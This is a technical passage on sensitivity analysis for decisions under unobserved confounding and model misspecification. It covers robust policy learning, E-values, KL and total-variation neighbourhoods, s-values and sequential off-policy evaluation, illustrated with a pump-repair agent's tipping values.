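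The baseline has zero regret against itself, so if it is among the candidates, the lowest worst-case regret cannot be above zero, and the selected policy should do no worse than the baseline. Kallus and Zhou prove that this holds up to an error that shrinks as the number of records grows. The guarantee requires that the candidate policies are not too complex, that every patient had some chance of each treatment, and that the true weights lie within the uncertainty set. The last condition fails if the analyst chooses too small a Lambda, and more data will not correct that mistake.

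One test of the method used hormone replacement therapy, a treatment for menopausal symptoms that doctors had also begun prescribing to prevent heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomised trial of the therapy in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50 per cent less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease was more common among treated women, and the researchers stopped the trial early because the therapy's overall risks exceeded its benefits.

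Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and scored them on 13,594 women from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus a fixed amount for each treated woman to represent symptom relief. With a deduction of 0.93, policies that ignored hidden confounding did worse in the trial than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better for some values of Lambda. When the deduction was small and treatment helped few women, the robust policy avoided harm but could not improve on treating nobody. When the deduction was large and treatment helped almost everyone, the policies that ignored confounding did better than the robust policy because they treated more women.

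The confounding in this test was real, and the scores came from a randomised trial. However, Kallus and Zhou invented part of the benefit, and the trial results showed which values of Lambda worked well. An agent learning only from records would have to choose Lambda without those results.

### Exact bounds and different kinds of caution

Kallus and Zhou's method is more cautious than the marginal sensitivity model requires. Correct weights have to represent the actual number of patients of each kind, but the method applies this condition only to each treatment group as a whole. Its worst case can therefore include more older patients, for example, than the population contains. In *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2024) attribute the excessive caution of earlier methods to relaxed conditions like this. They restore the missing conditions and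 calculate the bound by convex optimisation, a standard technique for finding a minimum efficiently.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work to give an exact formula for the worst case. Among patients with the same recorded covariates, the formula gives the largest permitted weight to the worst 1 / (1 + Lambda) of the outcomes and the smallest permitted weight to the rest.

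With a Lambda of 2, the worst third of outcomes gets the largest weight. Of the 100 patients on treatment A, that third consists of the 30 who did not recover and 3.3 of those who did, each with a weight of 3. The other 66.7, who all recovered, each have a weight of 1.5. The patients who recovered therefore have a total weight of 10 + 100 = 110 out of 200, which gives a recovery rate of 0.55. This matches the earlier calculation because all the patients have the same covariates. When their covariates differ, the exact bound can be less pessimistic.

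Jin and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with a true Lambda of 4.48. A policy that ignored confounding treated 95 per cent of people. As the assumed Lambda rose, the share treated fell steeply under Kallus and Zhou's method and more gradually under the exact bound on improvement.

Exact bounds do not settle what an agent should do when the ranges for two actions overlap. Jin and colleagues analyse several decision rules, which can disagree. For treatments A and B with a Lambda of 2, the rules give these choices:

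| Decision rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case outcome | Lowest rate for A (0.55) with lowest rate for B (0.45) | A |
| Guaranteed improvement on baseline B | Lowest rate for A (0.55) with highest rate for B (0.70) | B |
| Guaranteed improvement on baseline A | Lowest rate for B (0.45) with highest rate for A (0.775) | A |
| Smallest worst-case loss compared with the better treatment | Possible loss of 0.15 from choosing A, or 0.325 from choosing B | A with probability 0.68, otherwise B |

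An agent that wants a guaranteed improvement keeps its baseline whenever the range for the effect includes zero, so two agents with different baselines can make opposite choices from the same data and the same Lambda. An agent that maximises its worst-case outcome never switches from A in this example, because even with no limit on hidden bias, the lowest possible rate is 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B. Its choice would look perfectly robust, although A could be 0.45 worse than B. The tipping value of 1.33 is the point at which B could be the better treatment, whether or not the agent would change its choice.

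The rules also give different recommendations on real data. Jin and colleagues analysed a study of job training for 9,223 disadvantaged adults in the United States, subtracting the average cost of $1,216 from the later earnings of each person who took part. With a Lambda of 1, both of their main rules recommended training for almost everyone. With a Lambda of 1.5 or more, the rule that required a guaranteed improvement recommended it for almost nobody. With a Lambda of 2, the rule that maximised the worst-case outcome still recommended training for people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144.

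Allowing for hidden bias can also increase the use of a treatment. In records on 3,826 children, a policy that ignored confounding assigned none of them to Head Start, the federal preschool programme for low-income families. At a Lambda of 3.6, the rule that maximised the worst-case outcome assigned a group of disadvantaged children to the programme. Jin and colleagues did not test either recommendation in a randomised trial.

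### Why policies are only partly ordered

If there is no hidden bias, an analyst with enough data can rank policies from best to worst by their expected outcomes. Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding*, show that hidden bias generally leaves only a partial order. They bound the hidden bias with Rosenbaum's Gamma. One policy dominates another if it has the better expected outcome in every case that Gamma permits. If each policy is better in some of those cases, neither dominates and the analyst cannot rank them from the data.

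Suppose a health programme could treat everybody, only young children, or nobody. The population has as many young children as older people, and the records contain 100 matched pairs from each group. The treated person did better in 80 of the pairs of children and 55 of the pairs of older people, and the untreated person did better in the rest. If every difference is the same size, treating everybody ranks first, treating only young children second, and treating nobody last.

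The tipping values, leaving aside chance error, are:

children only against nobody: 80 / 20 = 4.00

everybody against nobody: 135 / 65 = 2.08

everybody against children only: 55 / 45 = 1.22

At a Gamma of 3, treating children is still better than treating nobody. Treating everybody has the highest estimated value, but it might be better or worse than either of the other policies, because the older group's small benefit could be entirely due to bias.

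Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in data from the Garki Project, a study of malaria control in Nigeria between 1969 and 1976. Some villages received insecticide spraying and mass drug treatment. The researchers used 1,560 matched pairs to compare six policies: treating nobody, or treating the youngest 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of people. With a Gamma of 1, the candidates for the best policy were treating the youngest 60, 80 or 100 per cent. Treating the youngest 40 per cent became a candidate at a Gamma of 1.5, treating the youngest 20 per cent at 3, and treating nobody at 6. Yet at a Gamma of 4, only the 20 and 40 per cent policies still clearly improved on treating nobody.

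They also repeated the test with decision thresholds above zero, since a small improvement may not justify changing the policy. At a Gamma of 3.5, three policies reduced the average number of parasites per millilitre of blood. Only two reduced it by more than 1, and none could be shown to reduce it by more than 2.

An agent with more than two options therefore has a separate tipping value for each comparison between actions. The smallest value among the comparisons involving its chosen action is the level of bias at which that action might stop being the best. The action may still be better than doing nothing at much higher levels of bias.

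### Bias that two policies share

If we calculate a range for each of two policies and compare them by checking whether the ranges overlap, we can exaggerate the uncertainty, because the same hidden facts affect both policies. Zhang and colleagues point out the extreme case of comparing a policy with itself. The difference must be zero, but subtracting one end of the policy's range from the other gives a different answer.

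Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, directly calculate a range for the difference in performance between two policies. Suppose two policies decide which of 100 patients to enrol in a care programme. Both turn away the same 60 patients, of whom between 10 and 40 needed the programme, so each policy is right about between 20 and 50 of them. Suppose also that the new policy is known to make five more correct decisions than the old one among the other 40 patients. It then makes five more correct decisions overall, however many of the 60 needed the programme.

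The new policy makes exactly five more correct decisions, because the uncertainty about the 60 patients is the same for both policies and cancels out. An analyst who calculates each policy's range separately would miss this and conclude only that the new policy makes between 25 fewer and 35 more correct decisions.

In an experiment with synthetic data, Guerdan and colleagues compared policies by their true positive rates, the share of people with a condition whom each policy selects. They increased Lambda until the range for the difference included zero. They could confirm a difference up to a Lambda of 1.4 with separate ranges and up to 2.3 with the direct method. The policies and data were the same, so the lower limit was partly due to the weaker method. For some other measures, such as the share of selected people who have the condition, the direct method does not improve on separate ranges.

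Guerdan and colleagues also compared an algorithm that selects patients for extra care with the existing system, in which physicians see the algorithm's scores but make the final decision. The direct method indicated that the algorithm alone would be less reliable when turning patients away, in every group except White patients under 65. Separate ranges supported this only for patients aged 65 and over. The records were a synthetic version of real ones, and only about 1 per cent of patients had enrolled. That was too few to give useful ranges without strong assumptions, so they used a smaller sample in which about 18 per cent had enrolled.

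For an agent's choice, the calculation should likewise start from the difference between the actions' predicted values, because an error that raises or lowers both values equally cannot change which action ranks higher.

### An E-value for the pump agent

The E-value formula can be applied to any two probabilities. For the pump agent's predictions of 0.70 and 0.60, it gives 1.61, the same as for the two treatments. Whether this number has its usual meaning depends on where the predictions came from.

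If the success rates came from records of past repairs, pump age could be a hidden confounder. Pump age cannot explain away the advantage of repair A if its associations with the choice of repair and with success are both weaker than a risk ratio of 1.61. This is the ordinary causal interpretation, and it requires no new theory about agents.

Suppose instead that the predictions came from a physics simulation. Nobody chose which pumps got which repair, so no hidden variable could be associated with that choice. The simulation might still be wrong, perhaps because it assumes the wrong water pressure. The formula would still give 1.61, but that number would not describe any confounder that could have caused the error. The same problem arises if one prediction comes from repair records and the other from a manual, because the two success rates don't come from a single set of treatment decisions.

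Even when the records are confounded, the E-value measures the strength of confounding, not the size of the error in the agent's probabilities. If the predictions were 0.07 and 0.06, the risk ratio and the E-value would be the same as in the original example, but an error of 0.005 in each probability, rather than 0.05, would make the repairs equally good.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's policy does not depend on the hidden variable. An agent with a camera might recognise older pumps and repair them differently, even though the past records do not include age. Ishikawa and colleagues note that records missing a variable cannot be used to evaluate a policy that depends on it. The E-value of 1.61 would then apply to repair A's average advantage across all the pumps, but not to the agent's choice for a pump it recognises as old.

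## Measuring error as distance from the agent's model

A simulation or a manual can give an agent the wrong probabilities even without a confounder. To cover such cases, the analyst can allow any error that keeps the true probabilities within a set distance of the agent's. The tipping value then depends on how the analyst measures distance. The two usual measures, total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence, differ most for rare outcomes.

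### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is also the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the agent gives repair A a 0.70 chance of success and the true chance is 0.65, the distance is 0.05.

Moving probability from one outcome to another changes expected utility by the amount moved times the difference between the two utilities. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, moving an amount e can therefore change expected utility by at most e. If the prediction for every action can be off by up to e, the preference gap shrinks by at most 2e, so the earlier half-gap rule still holds. No reversal is possible while:

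e < preference gap / 2

The tipping value for the pump is again 0.05, but the argument now holds for any number of outcomes. If the utilities span a range R instead of 1, the limit is the gap divided by 2R. The rule covers a single choice, whereas in a long plan errors can accumulate from step to step.

The rule can be too cautious. If repair A were certain to restore half the pump's output (a utility of 0.50) and repair B were certain to restore 40 per cent, the worst possible shift would lower repair A's expected utility by only 0.5e and raise repair B's by only 0.6e. The tipping value would be 0.10 / 1.1 = 0.091, although the gap is still 0.10.

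### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the worst case

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio. If p is the agent's probability for an outcome and q is the alternative, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of:

q × ln(q / p)

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it usually changes if p and q swap places.

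To find the tipping value for the pump, let both repairs move to the same success rate q, and require that each has moved the same distance. The two divergences are equal when:

q × ln(0.70 / 0.60) = (1 − q) × ln(0.40 / 0.30)

This gives q = 0.651 and makes each divergence 0.0055 nats, which describes almost the same error as 0.05 despite being a much smaller number. For small errors, the divergence is roughly the squared shift in expected utility divided by twice the utility's variance. Halving the preference gap therefore halves the tipping value in total variation but reduces the KL tipping value to about a quarter.

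A pump that either works or doesn't can only do worse than predicted in one way. With more outcomes, the analyst has to find the most harmful distribution at a given distance. One way is to choose q to minimise:

expected utility under q + (1 / λ) × KL divergence of q from p

The number λ controls how far q can stray, and a larger λ allows a larger distance. Writing u for the utility of each outcome, the two terms combine into a single sum:

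(1 / λ) × sum of q × ln(q / (p × e^(−λu)))

This is smallest when q is proportional to p × e^(−λu). The worst case multiplies each probability by a factor that falls exponentially as utility rises, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

Suppose a repair can leave the pump fully working, running at half speed or broken. With λ at 0.446, the tilt looks like this:

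| Outcome | Utility | Agent's probability | Factor | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.516 |
| Half speed | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.215 |
| Broken | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.269 |

Expected utility falls from 0.70 to 0.62 at a distance of 0.017 nats. The worst case under total variation would produce the same fall by moving about 0.08 of the probability from "fully working" to "broken", leaving the probability of "half speed" unchanged.

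### Watson and Holmes's tools for decisions

Watson and Holmes build their method on this tilt. They work with losses instead of utilities, so their worst case, called the least favourable distribution, gives extra weight to outcomes with high losses. They take the KL neighbourhood from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work in macroeconomics. As the radius grows, the worst case approaches certainty of the worst outcome, and minimising expected loss under it approaches the minimax rule that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950.

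The neighbourhood covers only the uncertain quantities that the loss depends on, so errors about repair times do not increase the distance if time does not affect utility.

Watson and Holmes recommend some simpler diagnostics before any of this. One is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. The analyst starts with all the outcomes, gradually discards the best ones, and notes when the preferred action stops being the best. Suppose repair B always restores the pump to 60 per cent of its output, while repair A still works completely 70 times in 100 and otherwise fails. Among the worst 75 outcomes in 100 for repair A, 45 are successes, so their average utility is 0.60, the same as repair B's. Repair A therefore loses its lead once the analyst discards the best quarter of its outcomes. In another diagnostic, the analyst recalculates the expected losses without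 each data point in turn, to check whether a few records determine the choice.

The analyst can compare two actions by calculating each one's worst-case loss within the neighbourhood separately and finding the radius at which their ranking changes. This shows when a cautious agent would switch. Watson and Holmes instead tilt the distribution towards outcomes where the chosen action does worse than the alternative. The tipping value is the radius at which the expected difference between the two actions reaches zero.

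An alternative to worst-case analysis draws many random distributions centred on the original model and counts how often each action is best. A concentration parameter sets how close the draws stay to the model.

A fictitious vaccination decision shows how much the methods can differ. Under the existing policy, patients see a doctor when they fall ill. This policy had a slightly lower expected loss than mass vaccination, but its loss varied more. Comparing each policy's separate worst case favoured vaccination at a very small radius. Yet under random changes to the model, vaccination was never more likely than the existing policy to be best, even when the randomly drawn models were far from the original.

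Their larger application concerns breast cancer screening. In the 2015 preprint, whose screening figures differ from those in the published version, they simulated 10,000 life histories from a model of how the disease progresses. Each screen added 0.001 to the loss, and a tumour that screening missed, or that developed before the first screen, added 1. Screening every 15 months from age 59 gave the lowest expected loss.

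Watson and Holmes calculated the least favourable distribution for this schedule at radii of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 nats, which they equate with reassigning 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the probability. Even at very small radii, screening every 15 months from age 55 had a lower worst-case loss than this schedule. Under random changes, this schedule was the most likely to be best only when the draws were close to the model. When the draws were further away, screening every 18 months from age 59 was the most likely to be best, although the model had ranked it last of the six leading schedules.

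However, the expected losses of these schedules were almost equal, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Watson and Holmes therefore distinguish decision robustness, where errors do not change the best action, from loss robustness, where errors do not much change the chosen action's expected loss. The screening choice was loss robust but not decision robust, and a tipping value measures only decision robustness.

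### Can a wrong model look robust?

Robert and Rousseau (2016) were among several statisticians who replied to Watson and Holmes's 2016 paper. In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, they objected that KL neighbourhoods can give a "fake impression of robustness". Their objection concerns the posterior, the distribution of an analyst's beliefs about an unknown quantity after seeing the data. With a large data set, the posterior concentrates on a narrow range of values. A neighbourhood of fixed radius around it then contains only distributions with nearly the same values, so the decision looks safe even if the model is badly wrong.

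For example, suppose the pump agent's unknown quantities are the success rates of the two repairs. With 100 records of each repair, the KL distance at which the repairs tie is about 0.56 nats per repair. With 10,000 records of each, it is about 56 nats, because each success rate would have to move more than ten times its typical chance error. If technicians reserved new seals for newer pumps, the data would be equally biased in both cases, but the agent's choice would appear a hundred times more robust with the larger sample.

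Robert and Rousseau thought that a neighbourhood based on L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, might behave differently, though they were far from certain. It does for the pump, where moving 9 per cent of the posterior probability to a success rate of 0 for repair A and 1 for repair B produces a tie whether there are 10,000 records or a million.

The analyst can also avoid the problem by drawing the neighbourhood around the predicted outcome of the next repair instead of around the posterior for the success rate. Watson and Holmes's framework allows this because the uncertain quantity can be a future observation. The tipping value is then 0.0055 nats, regardless of how many records the agent has.

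The problem of choosing the radius is harder to fix. Robert and Rousseau point out that KL neighbourhoods are abstract, so an expert has little intuition about how large one should be, and they suggest setting limits on a quantity of interest instead. A repair engineer might accept that a success rate could be off by five percentage points but have no opinion about 0.0055 nats. Watson and Holmes also regard calibrating KL divergence as an open problem. They prefer KL divergence partly because they prove that it is the only divergence of its type that gives the same least favourable distribution whether the data arrive together or in batches. Robert and Rousseau doubt that this property matters here.

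They find the method most convincing when the agent chooses between a few actions. If the pump agent chose a water pressure from a continuous range, almost any error in its model would move the best setting slightly, so the tipping value would be zero. It would then be more useful to calculate how much utility the agent loses by keeping its original setting.

Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, accepts the neighbourhood approach where the loss depends only on the action and the unknown quantities. He is more sceptical where the loss also depends on data already observed, since there is no uncertainty about those data. He stresses that a wrong model can suit one purpose and fail another. Suppose nine repairs in ten take 1 hour and the tenth takes 11, so the mean is 2 hours and the median is 1. A model that wrongly assumes symmetrical errors around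 2 hours still gives the best prediction if the penalty is the square of the error. If the penalty is the size of the error in hours, the average penalty is 1.8 for predicting 2 hours and 1.0 for predicting 1 hour.

A broader criticism is that *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* starts with a model and expands it into a neighbourhood of alternatives, whereas statistical decision theory starts with all the states of the world that the decision maker considers possible. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) observes that the original models in robust decision analyses often make strong assumptions, and that the neighbourhoods often relax them only modestly. An agent's choice may stay the same under every alternative in such a neighbourhood because all of them share the same mistaken assumption.

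### The s-value and a preference gap

A causal finding can also fail because the population changes. A treatment that helps on average in one city may not help in another, even if nothing was wrong with the original study. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure how large a change it would take. They find the closest population in which the effect is zero, calculate its KL divergence from the original, and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

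s = e^(−smallest KL divergence at which the effect is zero)

An s-value near 1 means that a very small shift would remove the effect. They expect researchers mainly to rank findings by stability, but for those who want a threshold, they recommend treating values above 0.6 as a warning. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a distance of 0.51 nats.

The measure was demonstrated on Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have nearly identical regression lines but look completely different on a graph. All four have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002. The s-value is 0.465 for the first set and 0.63 for the second, which exceeds the warning level. It is 0 for the last two, where no reweighting of the existing points removes the slope. The p-value does not distinguish the four sets because it measures only chance error.

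For an effect that is the average of some quantity Z, the calculation reduces to a search over a single number, λ:

s = smallest value over λ of the average of e^(λZ)

The distribution that achieves the minimum is again an exponential tilt of the original.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler did not design the s-value for AI agents, but a preference gap is also an average. Let Z be the utility of repair A minus the utility of repair B for a given pump. Suppose that whether one repair would work has no bearing on whether the other would. Only repair A works for 0.70 × 0.40 = 28 per cent of pumps, only repair B works for 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 per cent, and the repairs do equally well on the other 54 per cent. The average is then:

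0.54 + 0.28 × e^λ + 0.18 × e^(−λ)

Its smallest value is 0.54 + 2 × √(0.28 × 0.18) = 0.989. This corresponds to a distance of 0.011 nats, or 0.0055 per repair, which matches the earlier calculation.

The s-value depends on how much the sets of pumps that each repair would fix overlap, which repair records cannot show because each pump received only one repair at a time. If repair B worked only on pumps that repair A would also fix, the s-value would be 0.90. If the overlap were as small as possible, it would be 0.993. An agent with a simulator could try both repairs on the same simulated pump, but the answer would depend on the model whose errors are in question.

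The warning level of 0.6 is poorly suited to this setting. If repair A had a 0.90 chance of success and repair B only 0.30, the s-value under the same assumption of independence would still be 0.61, above the warning level, though few engineers would call that choice fragile. Gupta and Rothenhäusler based the level on their own experience and say any threshold should depend on how much the population is likely to change.

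The measure becomes more informative when the analyst restricts what can change. A directional s-value lets the distribution of one variable shift while everything else, given that variable, stays the same. Suppose half the pumps are new and half are old. Repair A works on 80 per cent of new pumps and 60 per cent of old ones, while repair B works on 50 per cent of new pumps and 70 per cent of old ones. The overall success rates are still 70 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. If only the mix of ages can change, the share of new pumps has to fall from a half to a quarter before the repairs tie, which gives an s-value of 0.88. If repair A were better for both ages, no change in the mix could produce a tie and the directional s-value would be 0. The agent's operator could then look for sources of error other than the age of the pumps.

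Dhawan and colleagues extend the s-value to decision thresholds other than zero. For example, if repair A cost 0.05 more than repair B, the pump's general s-value would rise from 0.989 to about 0.997. They also propose a Bayesian version that accounts for how plausible each shift is. They consider an s-value hard to interpret on its own and recommend comparing values for different kinds of shift.

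### Rare outcomes and missing ones

An error can be small by one distance and very large by the other. The table lists some possible errors in the agent's prediction for repair A. Here, a burst pipe has a utility of −20, and any bursts replace ordinary failures.

| Error | Total variation distance | KL divergence (nats) | Fall in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success is 0.65, not 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
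| Chance of success is 0.94, not 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a burst is 5 in 1,000, not 1 in a million | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a burst is 5 in 1,000, not zero | 0.005 | Infinite | 0.10 |

Total variation treats a five-point error the same wherever it occurs. KL divergence treats it as about ten times larger when the agent was nearly certain of success, because the probability of failure has risen from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. KL divergence therefore suits an agent whose confident predictions are more reliable. If the agent is overconfident, a KL neighbourhood allows the smallest errors in its confident predictions, which are the ones that most need checking.

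In the last row, the agent's model omits the burst pipe. No KL neighbourhood of finite radius contains the truth, because the formula divides by the agent's probability of zero. Tilting cannot reveal the danger either, because it multiplies the agent's probabilities, and zero times any factor is zero. The s-value has the same limitation, because Gupta and Rothenhäusler consider only populations that reweight outcomes already possible in the original population. For the pump, the KL tipping value stays at 0.0055 nats and the s-value at 0.989, whether or not the new seal can burst the pipe.

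Watson and Holmes also consider the divergence with p and q exchanged, which is finite in this case, at 0.005 nats. However, their numerical method represents each alternative model by reweighting outcomes drawn from the original model, so it still cannot include an outcome that the original model never produces.

Total variation accounts for the burst pipe only if the analyst adds it to the list of outcomes. The utilities then span 21 instead of 1, so the half-gap rule guarantees the choice only up to an error of 0.10 / 42 = 0.0024. The exact tipping value is 0.0045, because each unit of probability moved from success to a burst lowers repair A's expected utility by 21, while repair B's can rise by at most 1 per unit. The agent's choice, which seemed safe against errors of five percentage points, is safe only against errors of less than half a point.

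Another option is an older construction that Watson and Holmes review, the contamination neighbourhood. It assumes that the model is right with probability 1 − ε and that with probability ε something else happens. If that something else is a burst pipe and only repair A can cause it, the expected utility of repair A becomes:

0.70 × (1 − ε) − 20 × ε

This falls to 0.60 when ε is 0.10 / 20.7 = 0.0048. The analyst has to say how bad the worst outcome could be, but not how the burst would happen. If the worst outcome has a utility of −2,000, the tipping value is 0.00005, and if utility has no lower limit, it is zero. Watson and Holmes assume that losses have an upper limit, which they consider reasonable for almost all applied problems.

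Errors in utility and in probability are hard to tell apart here. Robert and Rousseau cite the statistician Herman Rubin's remark that a Bayesian decision depends on probability and loss only through their product. A burst pipe twice as bad as the agent assumes has the same effect on expected loss as one twice as likely, so they argue that analysts should test the robustness of both the probability and the loss.

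The danger must also differ between the actions to change the decision. If the pipe is equally likely to burst during either repair, the gap becomes 0.10 × (1 − ε) and repair A stays ahead for any ε below 1. An analyst using a contamination neighbourhood therefore needs some idea of which actions could cause the outcome missing from the agent's model.

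## Sequences of decisions and planning in a learned model

The pump's tipping value of 0.05 applies to one choice between two repairs. Most agents make a series of choices, and each choice affects the situation they face next. A bias or model error too small to change any single choice can still make the wrong plan look best, because its effects build up from step to step.

### One hidden variable behind many decisions

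Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, often use records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would work. They weight each recorded sequence by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. Each weight is a product with one factor per decision, so errors in the factors multiply.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a toy example to show how large the resulting bias can be. A hidden variable U is 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest. A decision maker chooses between action 1 and action 0, T times in a row. The outcome is good whenever U is 1, whatever the actions, so no policy is better than any other. However, the decision maker leans towards action 1 when U is 1. The probability of action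 1 at each decision is:

if U is 1: √Gamma / (1 + √Gamma)

if U is 0: 1 / (1 + √Gamma)

The odds of action 1 are √Gamma in the first case and 1 / √Gamma in the second. Their ratio is Gamma, the largest that Rosenbaum's limit allows for each decision. With a Gamma of 1.5, the probabilities of action 1 are 0.55 and 0.45.

Now take the records in which the decision maker chose action 1 every time. Each of those choices was √Gamma times as likely if U was 1 as if U was 0. Over T decisions, good outcomes therefore outnumber bad ones among these records by a factor of:

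(√Gamma)^T = Gamma^(T/2)

For a Gamma of 1.5 and ten decisions, this is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The standard method estimates a success rate of 88 per cent for always choosing action 1 and 12 per cent for always choosing action 0, but the true rate is 50 per cent for both.

| Decisions | Distortion at a Gamma of 1.5 | Estimated success of always choosing action 1 | Gamma needed to make two equal policies look like 0.70 and 0.30 |
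|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 5.44 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 57.7 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

The last column gives the tipping value for the claim that action 1 is better. An analyst who thinks a Gamma of 2 is plausible could trust a gap between 0.70 and 0.30 after one decision, but not after five.

The example is extreme because U never changes and completely determines the outcome, but Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluation is almost always unreliable if hidden confounders can affect every decision. Long sequences also leave few relevant records. In the toy example with ten decisions, only about 1.4 sequences in 1,000 consist entirely of action 1. For this reason, estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps in Namkoong and colleagues' simulations.

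### Confounding in the first decision only

Sometimes hidden information mainly affects one decision. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics may notice an illness that the records leave out, but the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In that case, Gamma only has to limit the bias in the first decision.

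They tested this case on a simulator in which a patient's state consists of four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes, with 1,440 possible combinations. At each of up to five steps, the care team could start or stop antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. Discharge counted as +1 and death as −1. One policy always started with antibiotics and another never did. Both acted optimally afterwards. In the simulator, starting with antibiotics was better.

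In the simulated records, doctors more often started antibiotics for patients whose hidden variable favoured recovery. This made the policy with antibiotics look better than it was and the policy without them look worse. In later steps, the doctors took the optimal action with probability 0.85 and otherwise switched the blood-pressure drugs on or off, regardless of the hidden variable.

Namkoong and colleagues compared two ways of calculating the worst case. The naive bound divides every good outcome by Gamma and multiplies every bad one by Gamma. Suppose half of all patients received antibiotics, and of those, 80 per cent went home and 20 per cent died, an average outcome of 0.60. With a Gamma of 2, the naive bound is:

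0.80 / 2 − 0.20 × 2 = 0

This is too pessimistic for two reasons. The adjusted shares, 0.40 and 0.40, add up to only 0.80 of the patients. The calculation also adjusts outcomes that are already recorded, when the only unknown is how the untreated half would have done with antibiotics. The improved bound corrects both faults. With antibiotics, the untreated half could have had up to twice as many deaths per discharge as the treated half. In that case, their ratio of discharges to deaths would be 80:40 instead of 80:20, and their average outcome would be 0.33. Averaging this with the treated half's recorded 0.60 gives a worst case of 0.47 for all patients.

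The difference was just as important in the simulation, where the true Gamma was 5. Using the improved bound, an analyst could conclude that starting with antibiotics was better up to a Gamma of 5.6, compared with only 1.75 using the naive bound. Namkoong and colleagues call these tipping values design sensitivities. An analyst with the naive bound would therefore have called a correct conclusion fragile, while one with the improved bound could have defended it against the bias actually present.

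They also simulated two programmes to help minimally verbal children with autism communicate. One used a speech-generating device throughout, while the other started with a therapist and added the device for children who responded slowly. In one version, the second programme was worse, but hidden confounding with a Gamma of 2 made it look better. The improved bound correctly showed that bias of this size could explain the apparent advantage. In another test, where the second programme was better and the data had no hidden confounding, the tipping value was 2.78 with the improved bound and 1.32 with the naive one.

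The Gamma of 5.6 for sepsis depends on the assumption that only the first decision is confounded. Using the toy example's arithmetic, a Gamma of 1.41 at each of five decisions causes as much distortion as a Gamma of 5.6 at one. Namkoong and colleagues could not extend their method to even a few confounded decisions, because finding the worst case then becomes a much harder optimisation problem.

### Limits on what happens next

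Gamma restricts how strongly a hidden variable affects the decisions. An analyst can instead restrict how strongly it affects their consequences. Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, do this with a parameter called Delta:

1 / Delta ≤ (odds of the next state given the hidden variable) / (odds of the next state on average) ≤ Delta

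In the pump agent's model, the average odds of success are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 for repair A and 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 for repair B. If an unrecorded trait of this particular pump lowers A's odds and raises B's by the same factor, the repairs tie at a Delta of √(2.33 / 1.5) = 1.25. Delta limits a different influence from Gamma or Lambda, so its tipping value can't be meaningfully compared with theirs.

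Lally and colleagues used the limit to ask the counterfactual question of which policy would have been best for one patient, given what happened to that patient. They used the same sepsis simulator but hid whether the patient had diabetes, which affects every step. To choose Delta, they hid each recorded vital sign in turn, calculated how much this changed the odds of the next state, and took the largest change. They then looked for the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

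On a scale where death counts as −10 and discharge as +10, the method predicted an average improvement of 3.4 for diabetic patients over the treatment they had received. The policies achieved an improvement of 7.4 when tested on the full simulator. For patients without diabetes, the method predicted a loss of 0.5, but the policies gained 5.0. These averages come from samples of ten courses of treatment, and results varied between courses by more than the averages.

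The predictions were too low partly because the method lets the worst case assume a different hidden variable at each step, so a patient could be diabetic on Monday and not on Tuesday. Requiring one consistent hidden variable would give a tighter bound, but Lally and colleagues could not guarantee finding the true worst case under that requirement.

Robust Markov decision processes use similar limits without assuming any hidden variable. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a sequential decision problem in terms of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward at each step. The robust version lets those probabilities vary within a set distance of the agent's model, usually independently for each state and action. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under the worst model in the set, the best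 policy for the original model can do substantially worse than choosing at random.

### The action gap

A planning agent compares actions by value, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes an action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The action gap is the value of the best action minus the value of the second best, so it is the preference gap with all later consequences included.

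The half-gap rule also applies to errors in action values. In *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, Pokou (2026) concludes that the choice can change only in states where the gap is no larger than twice the error. If action values could be off by up to 0.02, every choice with a gap above 0.04 would stay the same.

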